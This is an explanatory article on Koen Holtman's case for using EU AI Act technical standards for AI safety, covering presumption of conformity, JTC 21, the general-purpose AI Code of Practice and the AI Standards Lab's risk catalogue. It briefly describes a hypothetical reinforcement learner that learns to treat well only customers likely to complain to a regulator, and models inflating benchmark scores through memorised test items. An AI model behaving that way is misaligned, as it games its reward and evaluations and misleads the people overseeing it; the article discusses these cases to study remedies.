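# Koen Holtman on technical standards and the EU AI Act as routes to AI safety

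## Koen Holtman and the legal force of European technical standards

Koen Holtman is a Dutch computing scientist who researches AI safety and sits on the committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. According to a biography from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, he has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology and has worked as a systems architect in several industrial research organisations. On his profile at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Holtman says that he funds his safety research himself and takes part in standards work under the company name Holtman Systems Research. His posts there, which date from 2019 to 2021, are mostly technical, and several concern corrigibility, the property of an AI agent that lets people switch it off or change its goals.

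Holtman works on AI alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as the people it serves or affects want it to. Much of the field's discussion takes place among rationalists, who gather at LessWrong, and effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. Holtman writes on both groups' forums, but told LessWrong readers "I am not a rationalist" and wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, "I am not an EA, but I am an alignment researcher." He argues that law and standards can make developers build safer AI. Whether they can depends first on how a voluntary standard gains legal force.

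### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document in which experts set down an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, under the "New Approach", EU product legislation has set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

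The AI Act follows the same pattern. In their explainer, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe it as a division of labour. The legislator states the safety outcomes that a provider must achieve. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The legislator also requires the provider to use generally acknowledged, state-of-the-art methods, but does not describe them. Technical experts write the methods down and revise them when the state of the art changes. Hadrien Pouget first wrote the explainer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Holtman and Tekla Emborg, of the Future of Life Institute, updated it in 2025.

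Their work has legal weight because of the presumption of conformity. If a provider shows that its system follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. A company without the presumption must argue from the text of the Act alone that its system complies.

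Under Article 40, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A standard that does not cover logging, for instance, gives its user no presumption about logging. Every standard the Commission cites will have an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. A finished standard that the Commission has not cited may still be good engineering advice, but it gives its user no presumption.

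The standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems, whose uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission asked for standards on ten topics:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
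- conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act before it goes on sale

Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, though for now a voluntary Code of Practice clarifies the duties for those models. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. These dates replace the 2026 and 2027 dates in the explainer.

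### From request to citation

The Commission takes the first of the six steps in the process by writing a standardisation request, which names the parts of the law that need standards and sets a delivery date. It consults the standards bodies and other interested parties on a draft, and representatives of the EU governments must approve the result. The standards bodies may refuse a request, but they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the date. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act in May 2023, and CEN and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, accepted it. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to make a further request, for standards that would let a provider comply with the AI Act and other EU product law together. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Parliament and Council (2026) want these joint standards to build on standards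 already cited under each law, so the joint standards can hardly come before the separate ones.

The standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 and of which Holtman is a member. Its experts join through national standards bodies, which is one way companies, governments and civil society groups take part. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. Confidentiality rules forbid the experts to reveal working drafts or ongoing discussions. A code of conduct requires them to work for the net benefit of the European community, which may mean setting aside the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel. A draft moves forward when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. Commission officials observe the meetings and comment on drafts but do not write them.

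European bodies prefer to build on international standards from ISO and IEC, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement bars countries from using standards to block trade. Sometimes an international standard does not fit the Act well enough. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the Act's quality management system, so the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management.

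At the enquiry stage, the national standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often conflict, and the working group has to find a compromise or reject some of them. A country whose comment is rejected may vote "no" later. If the response is very hostile, the experts may have to rewrite large parts of the draft and hold a second enquiry. They can also drop the disputed material, but Pouget and colleagues note that the standard may then no longer cover everything in the request. Given the wording of Article 40, a provider gets no presumption for the part that the experts dropped.

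The formal vote is again up to the national bodies, which accept or reject the revised text. A rejection can lead to another round of drafting. Comments submitted with a "yes" vote should propose only minor edits. If they accept the text, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, typically for sale.

Finally, the Commission assesses whether the published standard satisfies its request and matches the Act. In some fields it hires outside consultants to check whether standards are suitable, but for the AI Act it chose to do this itself. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts an implementing act that cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An expert such as Holtman therefore has most influence during drafting and when the working group answers the enquiry comments, but he cannot give the text legal effect.

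### What a standard could add to Article 9

Article 9 of the Act shows how much the legislator left to experts. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity (as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give the system's users the information they need. Article 9(5), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Under Article 8(1), the provider must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

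The Omnibus did not change the wording of either provision, but it added a power that may narrow Article 9's application to some products. The Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must first judge the remaining risk of unfair rejections acceptable. Article 9(5) does not say whether the risk must be acceptable to the company, the employers who buy the software, or the applicants. This is the first thing that Pouget and colleagues suggest a standard could settle. A standard could also set out how to reach the judgement, for example through a team whose members between them understand recruitment, what society expects of it, and what current AI can do. It could explain when to consult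 the people affected and how to design the consultation, describe suitable techniques for estimating the residual risk, and list the hazards that any competent practitioner should know about. The company would then have definite steps to follow and document, and an authority could check them.

None of this produces a numerical limit of the kind experts can often set in food safety. For example, lead in a certain food is at an acceptable level if a laboratory finds less than a set number of parts per million in a representative sample. People who know little toxicology can then apply that limit. Pouget and colleagues think the high-risk AI standards are unlikely to contain anything similar, because the Act covers too diverse a field and AI lacks the experience built up with products that have been on the market for decades or centuries. They expect the standards to define processes instead,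 which will need experts to run them correctly.

The argument from diversity is convincing against a single threshold for every high-risk system, but it has less force against thresholds for one narrow use, where measurements and experience could accumulate as they did for food. Process standards are also harder to enforce. An inspector can check a lead limit by sending a sample to a laboratory, but checking a process standard means assessing whether competent people exercised their judgement well. In legal scholarship, *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* helps clarify "acceptable" by linking it to established ideas in risk regulation, including the test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". That test gives the experts a principle, though they would still have to apply it case by case.

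### Complying without a harmonised standard

A provider may ignore the standards and work from its own reading of the Act, with help from handbooks, industry guides or lawyers. Public authorities also publish guidance. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, offers expressly non-binding practical recommendations for the period before harmonised standards arrive. Such guidance may come sooner than a standard or suit a particular business better, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

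The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, which do bring the presumption. *Article 41*, which the Omnibus did not amend, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways: no standards body accepted it, the standards missed the deadline, they deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. If the Commission later cites a suitable harmonised standard, it must repeal the common specifications that cover the same requirements.

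Common specifications are somewhat more binding than harmonised standards. A provider that departs from the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas one that ignores a harmonised standard only loses the presumption of conformity. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* calls the specifications "mandatory", which is too strong because Article 41 allows alternatives. According to the same report, Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications at the time.

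Whichever method a provider uses, it must put a high-risk system through conformity assessment. Some systems need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by national authorities. For others, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The European Commission's *Article 43*, read with the 2026 amendments, sets out the following routes.

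| Type of high-risk system | Provider fully applies cited standards or common specifications | Provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III (points 2 to 8) | Internal control | Internal control |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section A | Procedure in the product law, including any self-assessment that it allows | Procedure in the product law, but no self-assessment where that law makes it depend on harmonised standards |

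A provider of a biometric system therefore has to go to an outside assessor, called a notified body, until the Commission cites standards or adopts common specifications. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

The Omnibus changed the rules for products. The assessment now includes the provider's quality management system. If the product law does not require an outside body, a manufacturer does not need one merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. A system that counts both as part of such a product and as an Annex III use follows the product route. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this group and into Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

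Standards do not affect who assesses the systems in the middle row of the table, which include AI for education, hiring and the administration of justice. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holtman noted that a provider unable to comply with the standards would have other legal options, but that these "will not give you a loophole to evade all expert scrutiny". Article 43 supports this claim for biometric systems. For the rest of Annex III, the article requires only the provider's own assessment before sale, so independent scrutiny depends on market surveillance authorities, who may look at the system only once it is in use. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to these uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist to do the work.

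## His case for alignment researchers joining standards work, 2021 to 2023

Holtman laid the groundwork for his case in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), which he presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He wrote it for everyone in the debate about AI, including people without technical training. The paper discusses what outsiders can usefully demand of the people who design AI systems, a question that standards committees also face, though it does not ask anyone to join one. Holtman considers a demand useful if the technology to meet it exists.

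Holtman doubts that "aligned" has one objectively true meaning. He would rather have representatives of everyone affected debate what it should mean and agree on a social contract, a set of rights and obligations. A developer that met its obligations would then have the moral right to call its system aligned. The presumption of conformity works similarly, except that the right is legal. He warns that people may soon stop accepting a contract that nobody enforces or updates.

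### Demands on the parts of an AI system

AI researchers usually equate intelligence with the ability to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. Holtman grants that this definition has been productive, because it gives researchers something to measure, but he thinks it narrows the debate about alignment. Comparing an AI system with a company that cares only about profit shows many ways the system could go wrong, but not what to ask for instead. He therefore looks at the parts inside a decision-making system, which he calls its cognitive architecture, and applies the term to companies and governments as well as machines.

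A law-abiding company, for example, has compliance officers who block illegal actions regardless of the effect on profit. Outsiders could demand that an AI system that chooses advertisements include a component that does the same job. The system would list the available advertisements, remove the illegal ones (such as gambling advertisements when the viewer is a minor), predict the profit from each of the rest and show the most profitable.

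Holtman suggests building the legal filter as an expert system, a 1980s technique in which programmers write the rules by hand. Few programmers want that job. He expects a machine learning researcher to propose a neural network that converts laws into rules automatically, which was an unsolved problem. People then conclude that nobody can meet the demand until more research succeeds, although the older technique could meet it now. This is what he means by the "narrative pull" of fashion. His example suits a system that picks from a list. An agent that writes text or code has no such list, so it would be much harder to write rules by hand that recognise an illegal action.

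A less familiar design in the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a company uses such a system to deal with customers and sets profit as the reward. If a regulator fines the company after complaints, the system may learn which customers are likely to complain and treat only them properly. Holtman's remedy is a "specifically incorrect world model", from which the designers remove the regulator so that the system cannot treat fines as a business cost. A simpler version leaves fines out of the reward. He also considers counting each fine a hundred times, or penalising mistreatment directly.

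Some invented figures show how these options differ. Proper service costs €30 per customer, the fine is €1,000, and the direct penalty is €40 for each customer mistreated.

| Chance that mistreatment leads to a fine | Ordinary profit maximiser | Fine counted 100 times | Fines left out | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Proper service | Proper service | Mistreatment | Proper service |
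| 1% | Mistreatment | Proper service | Mistreatment | Proper service |
| 0.01% | Mistreatment | Mistreatment | Mistreatment | Proper service |

Leaving out fines stops the system from favouring customers who complain, the problem Holtman set out to solve. In this example, though, the system then treats everyone equally badly. Only the direct penalty protects all three customers, and Holtman calls it safer than multiplying the fine. The penalty requires an agreed measure of incorrect treatment, which experts could set out in a technical standard, for example.

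Holtman announced *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* in a forum post of the same title, where a commenter objected that the system would learn to compensate for the distortions in its world model. Holtman answered that this would take an unusual combination of faults. The editing step would have to be open to such manipulation, and a feedback loop would have to introduce errors that exactly cancelled the edits without contradicting what the system had already observed. The commenter conceded the point but raised a more practical problem. Learned models sometimes spread a piece of knowledge across many internal numbers, which makes it hard to edit out. Developers would therefore have to use testing to prove that an edit had worked, and many regulators and businesspeople distrust such evidence. Holtman's paper also describes reliable editing of deep learning models as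 an open research problem. His demand is therefore easiest to meet where programmers build the world model by hand.

### Why he thinks the field neglects this work

IT projects often have one team specify what a system should do and another make it do that. The specification team has to deal with the people the system affects and with conflicts among them. Holtman thinks machine learning research attracts people who would rather avoid this, because it offers clear benchmarks and a career free of politics. In his experience, most technical experts deflect any attempt to involve them in specification, though he offers no survey or other data for this. He considers it unkind and probably futile to push them harder, and prefers to treat much of alignment as a problem of politics and systems engineering, to which other professions can contribute.

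He made related points in forum comments during 2022, though none was specifically about standards. In July, johnswentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) urged researchers to tackle the most important problems in their field instead of looking for clever ways around them. Holtman agreed and named two that he thought the alignment community was avoiding. One was to "affect policy in a positive way". The other was to pick some actual human values and write them by hand into open-source components for AI reward functions. Another commenter, Viktor Rehnberg, accepted the first but did not see what good the second would do. Holtman replied that anyone who worries about naively written reward functions should want to help people all over the world write better ones.

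Holtman made his remark about "demand pull" in the discussion of *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post from October 2022 or shortly before. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can, and "x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival. The post argues that AI systems which faithfully serve individual users could bring those users into dangerous conflict, so researchers should align AI with values that societies choose democratically. Holtman agreed that the community was overlooking such work. He expected it to grow mostly through "demand pull", with laws and regulators prohibiting some unaligned uses of AI and so creating a need for it.

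Demand of this kind can give companies a reason to pay for safety work they would otherwise skip, but it cannot guarantee that the work will succeed. Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that some researchers think a sufficiently powerful AI, trained by current methods, could not faithfully pursue any goal without starting to seek power. If they are right, a legal requirement to build an aligned version of such a system would effectively ban it until someone found a new method. Holtman's case is stronger for the demands in his 2021 paper, which he chose because engineers already had ways to meet many of them.

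The AI researcher Eric Drexler had complained that people ignored ways of preventing AI systems from colluding because they tacitly assumed that collusion was inevitable. Holtman thought the cause was more basic. He argued that people hesitate to enter a research area where few others work, because someone who wants citations or replies to a blog post does better in a populated one. In what appears to be his answer, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler called the pattern "spiral causation" and said he thought interest in systems made of several cooperating AIs was growing. If Holtman's explanation also holds for standards, telling researchers that the work matters will not be enough unless they also have colleagues who do it.

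On 14 September 2022, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Holtman wrote that many technical researchers consider only two cases, a single user or all of humanity, and so avoid the political questions that arise in between. In a follow-up, he recommended AI fairness research and its main conference, ACM FAccT, as places where people already discuss "aligned with whom" in sophisticated ways. The post's author agreed that researchers concerned with existential risk should pay more attention to the fairness field.

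Fairness researchers have not settled the question, however. Holtman notes in the paper that "erasing all distinctions between gender" in a model can have many technical definitions, some of which encode conflicting moral judgements. He wants stakeholders to choose between them. The field can offer a standards committee experience in turning a moral demand into something measurable and in explaining what each choice would mean.

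### "Deciding not to agree is always an option"

Holtman made his most direct argument for standards in a discussion that began in May 2023. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) offered to pay for studies of standards in other industries that might hold lessons for AI. He hoped that AI companies would adopt safety standards voluntarily, partly to protect their reputations, and that governments might later turn these standards into regulation. A commenter objected that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

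Holtman replied that the disagreement was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, because "Deciding not to agree is always an option." His argument runs as follows:

1. A committee writes a standard that is meant to define when a system is safe enough.
2. Its experts look for an evidence-based method of verifying that a certain kind of system reaches that level.
3. If they cannot agree on one, the standard contains no route by which such a system can comply. Usually this is implicit.
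4. If the law requires compliance before sale, the provider may not ship the system into the EU. For an online system, this means not letting it interact with EU residents.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from recruiters' decisions after the sale. The experts writing the standard agree that the ranking must stay accurate and not become discriminatory. They can agree on tests for a system that no longer changes, but some of them think no test before the sale can cover what this one will learn later. The finished standard therefore describes only tests for the version the customer will use. The company's software cannot comply because it will have changed within a week. Under Holtman's argument, the company then has to switch off the learning or stay out of the EU market, without anyone having to prove that the software is dangerous.

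Holtman thinks experts agree most easily on the worst cases. If they know that a technique makes a system "radioactively unpredictable", they soon agree that they cannot define a way to verify it. He acknowledges that deciding when something is safe enough is complicated in all but the most trivial fields, with or without standards.

The fourth step works only if the law requires providers to follow the standard. The AI Act does not, as Holtman concedes when he mentions the provider's other legal options. The hiring company could avoid the standard fairly easily, because under Article 43 it assesses its own system whether or not it follows one. It could write down why it considers the continued learning acceptable and begin selling. A market surveillance authority might disagree, but probably only after employers had used the software on real applicants. If the company sold face recognition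 instead, it would need a notified body's approval before the sale, and that body would have good reason to refuse without an agreed test.

Another participant in the discussion, who had worked in medical robotics, said that medical standards barely cover machine learning, so a company has to develop its own reasoning and convince the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. In this account, many companies avoid that risk by keeping the surgeon in control or using classical algorithms. This is only one person's account, but it supports Holtman's view that a gap in the standards can keep an uncertain technology off the market. The gap matters here because the FDA can refuse approval, whereas most high-risk uses under the AI Act face no equivalent check before sale.

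Experts who disagree about a subject may also leave it out of the standard, as Pouget and colleagues acknowledge in the explainer that Holtman helped to update. In the hiring example, the experts could publish a standard that covers accuracy at the time of sale but does not mention later learning. The company could then comply with the whole standard. It would have no presumption of conformity for later learning, but an inspector would find no clause that the software had failed. Holtman's third step assumes that the experts keep the requirement and lack only a test for it.

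Which of these happens depends on who takes part. A safety researcher can withhold agreement from a weak test, but a company engineer can do the same with a strict requirement. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of JTC 21, says that standards draw legitimacy from consensus and from including all relevant stakeholders, though with limitations in practice. A difficult requirement may be left out if no one insists on keeping it, which weakens Holtman's argument as a guarantee of safety but strengthens his case for taking part.

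Experts might also agree on a test that a dangerous system passes. Holtman has compared a deep neural network to an amateur's program that has been tweaked until it passes every test in a set, but might "fail spectacularly" on other inputs. He prefers to build safety properties in from the start. Refusing to agree protects the public only if the experts recognise that their tests are inadequate. Still, Holtman partly answers the original objection. A committee can write a useful standard before anyone knows how to verify every system, by limiting the standard to systems it knows how to verify.

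### The most advanced developers and the cost of researchers' time

While the AI Act was still a proposal, members of the Effective Altruism Forum had debated whether technical standards could make transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) safer. One commenter, apparently Peter Cihon, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, supported the idea but cautioned that standards seldom influence the most advanced developers. Normally those developers work out good practices, which standards then spread to everyone else. This raises the minimum level of safety, but alignment researchers worry most about the leading developers. He thought the difficulty was "not insurmountable", but said that overcoming it would mean departing from the usual course of standardisation.

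A more sceptical commenter expected that a safe developer would have to go beyond any standard, and thought standards might even slow down the most responsible companies and let a careless one win the race to AGI. Someone who worked on standards replied that leading companies would have the resources to comply and would face more public scrutiny, and pointed to the shared protocols that made the web possible. The sceptic found the comparison unhelpful because web protocols had produced many security flaws that people had to patch later. Another participant agreed that standards would not solve alignment but thought they could still be useful for steering research, limiting an AI agent's access to the internet, or giving governments a shared basis for monitoring AI development under international agreements.

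In a conversation with Lewis Bollard about farm animal welfare, Karnofsky reports that nearly all companies adopt standards that codify what the industry already does, while fewer adopt more demanding ones. This suggests why it is hard to get leading AI developers to follow voluntary standards. Holtman's route through the AI Act could change this, because a careless company cannot simply opt out of a legal duty. But the duty applies only within the reach of the law, and the standards that JTC 21 is drafting cover high-risk systems rather than the general-purpose models on which the leading developers compete. Companies may also break rules that bind them, and Seb Krier, another commenter in the forum debate, asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for transformative AI.

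The other main objection was that standards work takes researchers away from research. The post that opened the debate had already raised this, and Cihon agreed that it should be taken seriously. He suggested that AI laboratories copy large companies in other industries, which employ staff to follow standards work. These staff could invite a researcher to a single meeting or collect comments on a draft, so researchers would not have to spend years on a committee. Individuals could do the same for the wider safety community. He also advised prioritizing CEN and CENELEC, since companies might follow standards written for the AI Act even outside Europe.

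This arrangement fits Holtman's 2021 paper better than a general appeal to alignment researchers would. If most technical experts dislike negotiating with stakeholders, as he believes, few will make good long-term committee members, particularly since CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The committee could draw on a few people who enjoy such work and ask specialists for help with particular questions. Confidentiality makes this harder, because an expert who may not reveal a working draft cannot post a difficult clause on a forum for advice.

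## General-purpose AI and the AI Standards Lab, 2023 to 2025

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it largely left out general-purpose models. The proposal classified AI systems by the purpose their providers intended, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. A model that can write emails, correct software and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose. Most duties would therefore have fallen on the company that turned the model into a high-risk product, which might know little about how the developer had trained the model.

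After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament wanted developers of general-purpose AI models to have duties of their own. In June 2023 it adopted a text that required providers of these models, which it called "foundation models", to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the models and register them in an EU database. In November 2023, while Parliament was negotiating a common text with the EU governments, France, Germany and Italy objected to what they saw as excessive regulation and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, also objected. For a few weeks it seemed possible that the Act would omit the models or fail altogether.

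The negotiators announced an agreement on 8 December 2023. It kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added more for the most powerful ones. Policy specialists worried about catastrophic risk had hoped that the most important rules would also apply to open-source models, and they largely do. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

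Holtman commented only briefly on the deal in public. Under a forum post explaining it, he wrote that "speaking as a European" he found the post a pretty good summary and expected the full text in January or February. He did not say whether he thought the rules for models were strong enough. The Commission set up a separate process for the "codes of practice" in its announcement, though the post's author had guessed that they would come from JTC 21 and similar bodies. The separate process mattered for the work Holtman was about to expand.

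### The duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

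The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. Engineers often estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is well above it.

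This threshold is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than danger. If better methods let a developer match the abilities of the larger model in this example with a tenth of the computation, the new model would fall below the threshold but be no safer. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it may argue that its model does not.

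A provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties until a harmonised standard exists. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, this is because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. The legislators chose broad wording, such as "state-of-the-art" measures. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they can take years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025.

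The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) puts the number of stakeholders involved at nearly 1,000, while *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) puts it at more than 1,400. Only days before the duties took effect on 2 August, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code met the Act's requirements, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Providers of models already on the market had two more years to comply.

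*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. For high-risk systems, the European Commission started with standards, requesting them seven months before negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission regards codes and harmonised standards as similar tools, but a provider that follows the Code gets no presumption of conformity.

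Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Participants could criticise a weak test but could not veto it, so Holtman's argument that experts can always decide not to agree hardly applies to the Code. In 2024 and 2025, a safety researcher who wanted to influence the rules for the most advanced models had to persuade the Code's drafters.

### A workshop for standards texts

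*Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised jobs at the AI Standards Lab on 22 December 2023, two weeks after the political agreement. Holtman had started the Lab that March as a pilot project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out safety research. The Lab wanted to speed up JTC 21's work by writing contributions on AI risk management, explicitly including catastrophic risks. Its staff would review the research literature and turn it into "risk checklists" of risk sources, harms and measures.

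The Lab was looking for two or three full-time research analysts for eight to twelve months at $25 to $35 an hour, and was still raising the money to expand. Applicants needed to write well about technical subjects and have experience in a field such as machine learning, high-risk software or safety engineering, but did not have to live in the EU. The plan partly answered the objection that standards work takes up too much of researchers' time, because the Lab would pay people to do the writing and a researcher with a useful result could hand it over without joining a committee.

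Holtman invited safety researchers to get their results into "official AI safety standards that will be enforced by market regulators". "Enforced" was a little too strong, since the standards are voluntary. The Lab meant to write about the safe development and deployment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, while the Commission had asked the committee JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems. The two subjects overlap, because a company may build its software for ranking job applicants on a general-purpose model, and many of the model's weaknesses then become risks of the high-risk system. But a standard for the company that sells the ranking software cannot require the model's developer to test, for example, whether the model can help with biological weapons.

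The Lab planned to start with a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, and convert the relevant parts into contributions for JTC 21. A later version of the profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), adapts generic guidance, including the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, to the problems of companies that develop such models.

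By May 2024 there was a planned standard in which the checklists might be used. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) that the JTC 21 group on risk management had nearly agreed on a table of contents for its standard. The main text would contain requirements based on Article 9 and on the state of the art. An annex, provisionally called the "Risk Catalogue", would describe that state of the art by listing sources of AI risk, the harms they could lead to and possible measures. The group was already using PLOT4ai, a threat library designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá.

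Holtman wrote a style guide for newcomers who wanted to contribute to this annex. It explained how to write an entry the committee could use and gave tips on the jargon of standards, some of which would also help with other standards. He designed it so that members could share it freely outside JTC 21, which gave outsiders a practical way to contribute despite the confidentiality rules. Outsiders could write entries together, in public if they liked, and a member could then submit the result. But without access to the working draft, they could not see whether their entry duplicated another or contradicted a clause in the main text, and they depended on the member to tell them what they could change.

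### The catalogue

In October 2024 the Lab released its own catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), by Rokas Gipiškis, Ayrton San Joaquin, Ze Shen Chin, Adrian Regenfuß, Ariel Gil and Holtman. The authors surveyed published research on general-purpose AI and wrote a short, self-contained entry for each risk source or measure, often with an example. The entries follow a model from the collection of training data through training, evaluation and release to its effects on society. They are not tied to any particular law, and the authors gave up their copyright so that standards experts could copy the text.

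The catalogue labels 109 entries as risk sources and 83 as risk management measures, 15 of them experimental. At least one entry is mislabelled. It is listed as a measure but describes the risk that, when developers disagree about how cautiously to release a model, malicious users can turn to a company that releases one without restrictions.

Benchmark leakage shows how the entries fit together. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by memorising them. The catalogue distinguishes several ways this can happen. For instance, a benchmark may enter the training data in translation, or users may type its questions into a model whose developer later trains it on their conversations. The catalogue then lists five measures.

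| Measure | What it involves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Check the sources of web data against a blocklist and search the training data for overlap with known benchmarks | The search misses translated questions |
| Prevention | Remove leaked data, put a unique "canary" string in benchmark files, restrict access or keep adding recent questions | Someone copies the questions without the string |
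| Tracking (experimental) | Continuously monitor and document leaks | Nobody notices a leak |
| Reporting | Publish statistics on the overlap so that experts can reinterpret the score | The statistics leave out any overlap that the search missed |
| Choice of questions | Avoid questions with published solutions and give context for material from the internet | Someone publishes the solutions later |

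The catalogue itself points out the problem with translation, and the other weaknesses follow from how the measures work, but it gives no figure for how often they succeed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can really answer 60 per cent of them. If the model has also memorised another developer's leaked copy of 200 questions, it will score 68 per cent. A search for overlap finds 50 of the 200 and misses the rest, which were in translation. The developer removes those 50 and reports a score of about 66 per cent on the remaining questions. The developer has detected, removed and reported leaked data, yet three quarters of the leaked questions still inflate the score. To measure how reliable a search is, researchers would have to plant known questions in the training data of test models and count how many it finds.

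Memorised answers are more worrying on a test of safe behaviour, because they make a model look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, they make it look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may be too careful.

The authors acknowledge such limits, and warn that a model which passes its tests may still be unsafe to release. They consider wrongly concluding that a risk is under control one of the greatest problems in risk assessment. Testing by simulated attack can take hundreds of hours of expert work, and a company under pressure to ship a product will be tempted to move those staff elsewhere. On a poster about the catalogue, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues add that many measures are "in their infancy" or compete with a provider's other interests, and that too few address the risks that arise in evaluating models. Yet the poster defines a risk management measure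 as something that reduces risk when applied in its proper context. Listing a measure therefore assumes that it is effective, which is what a standards committee would most need to know.

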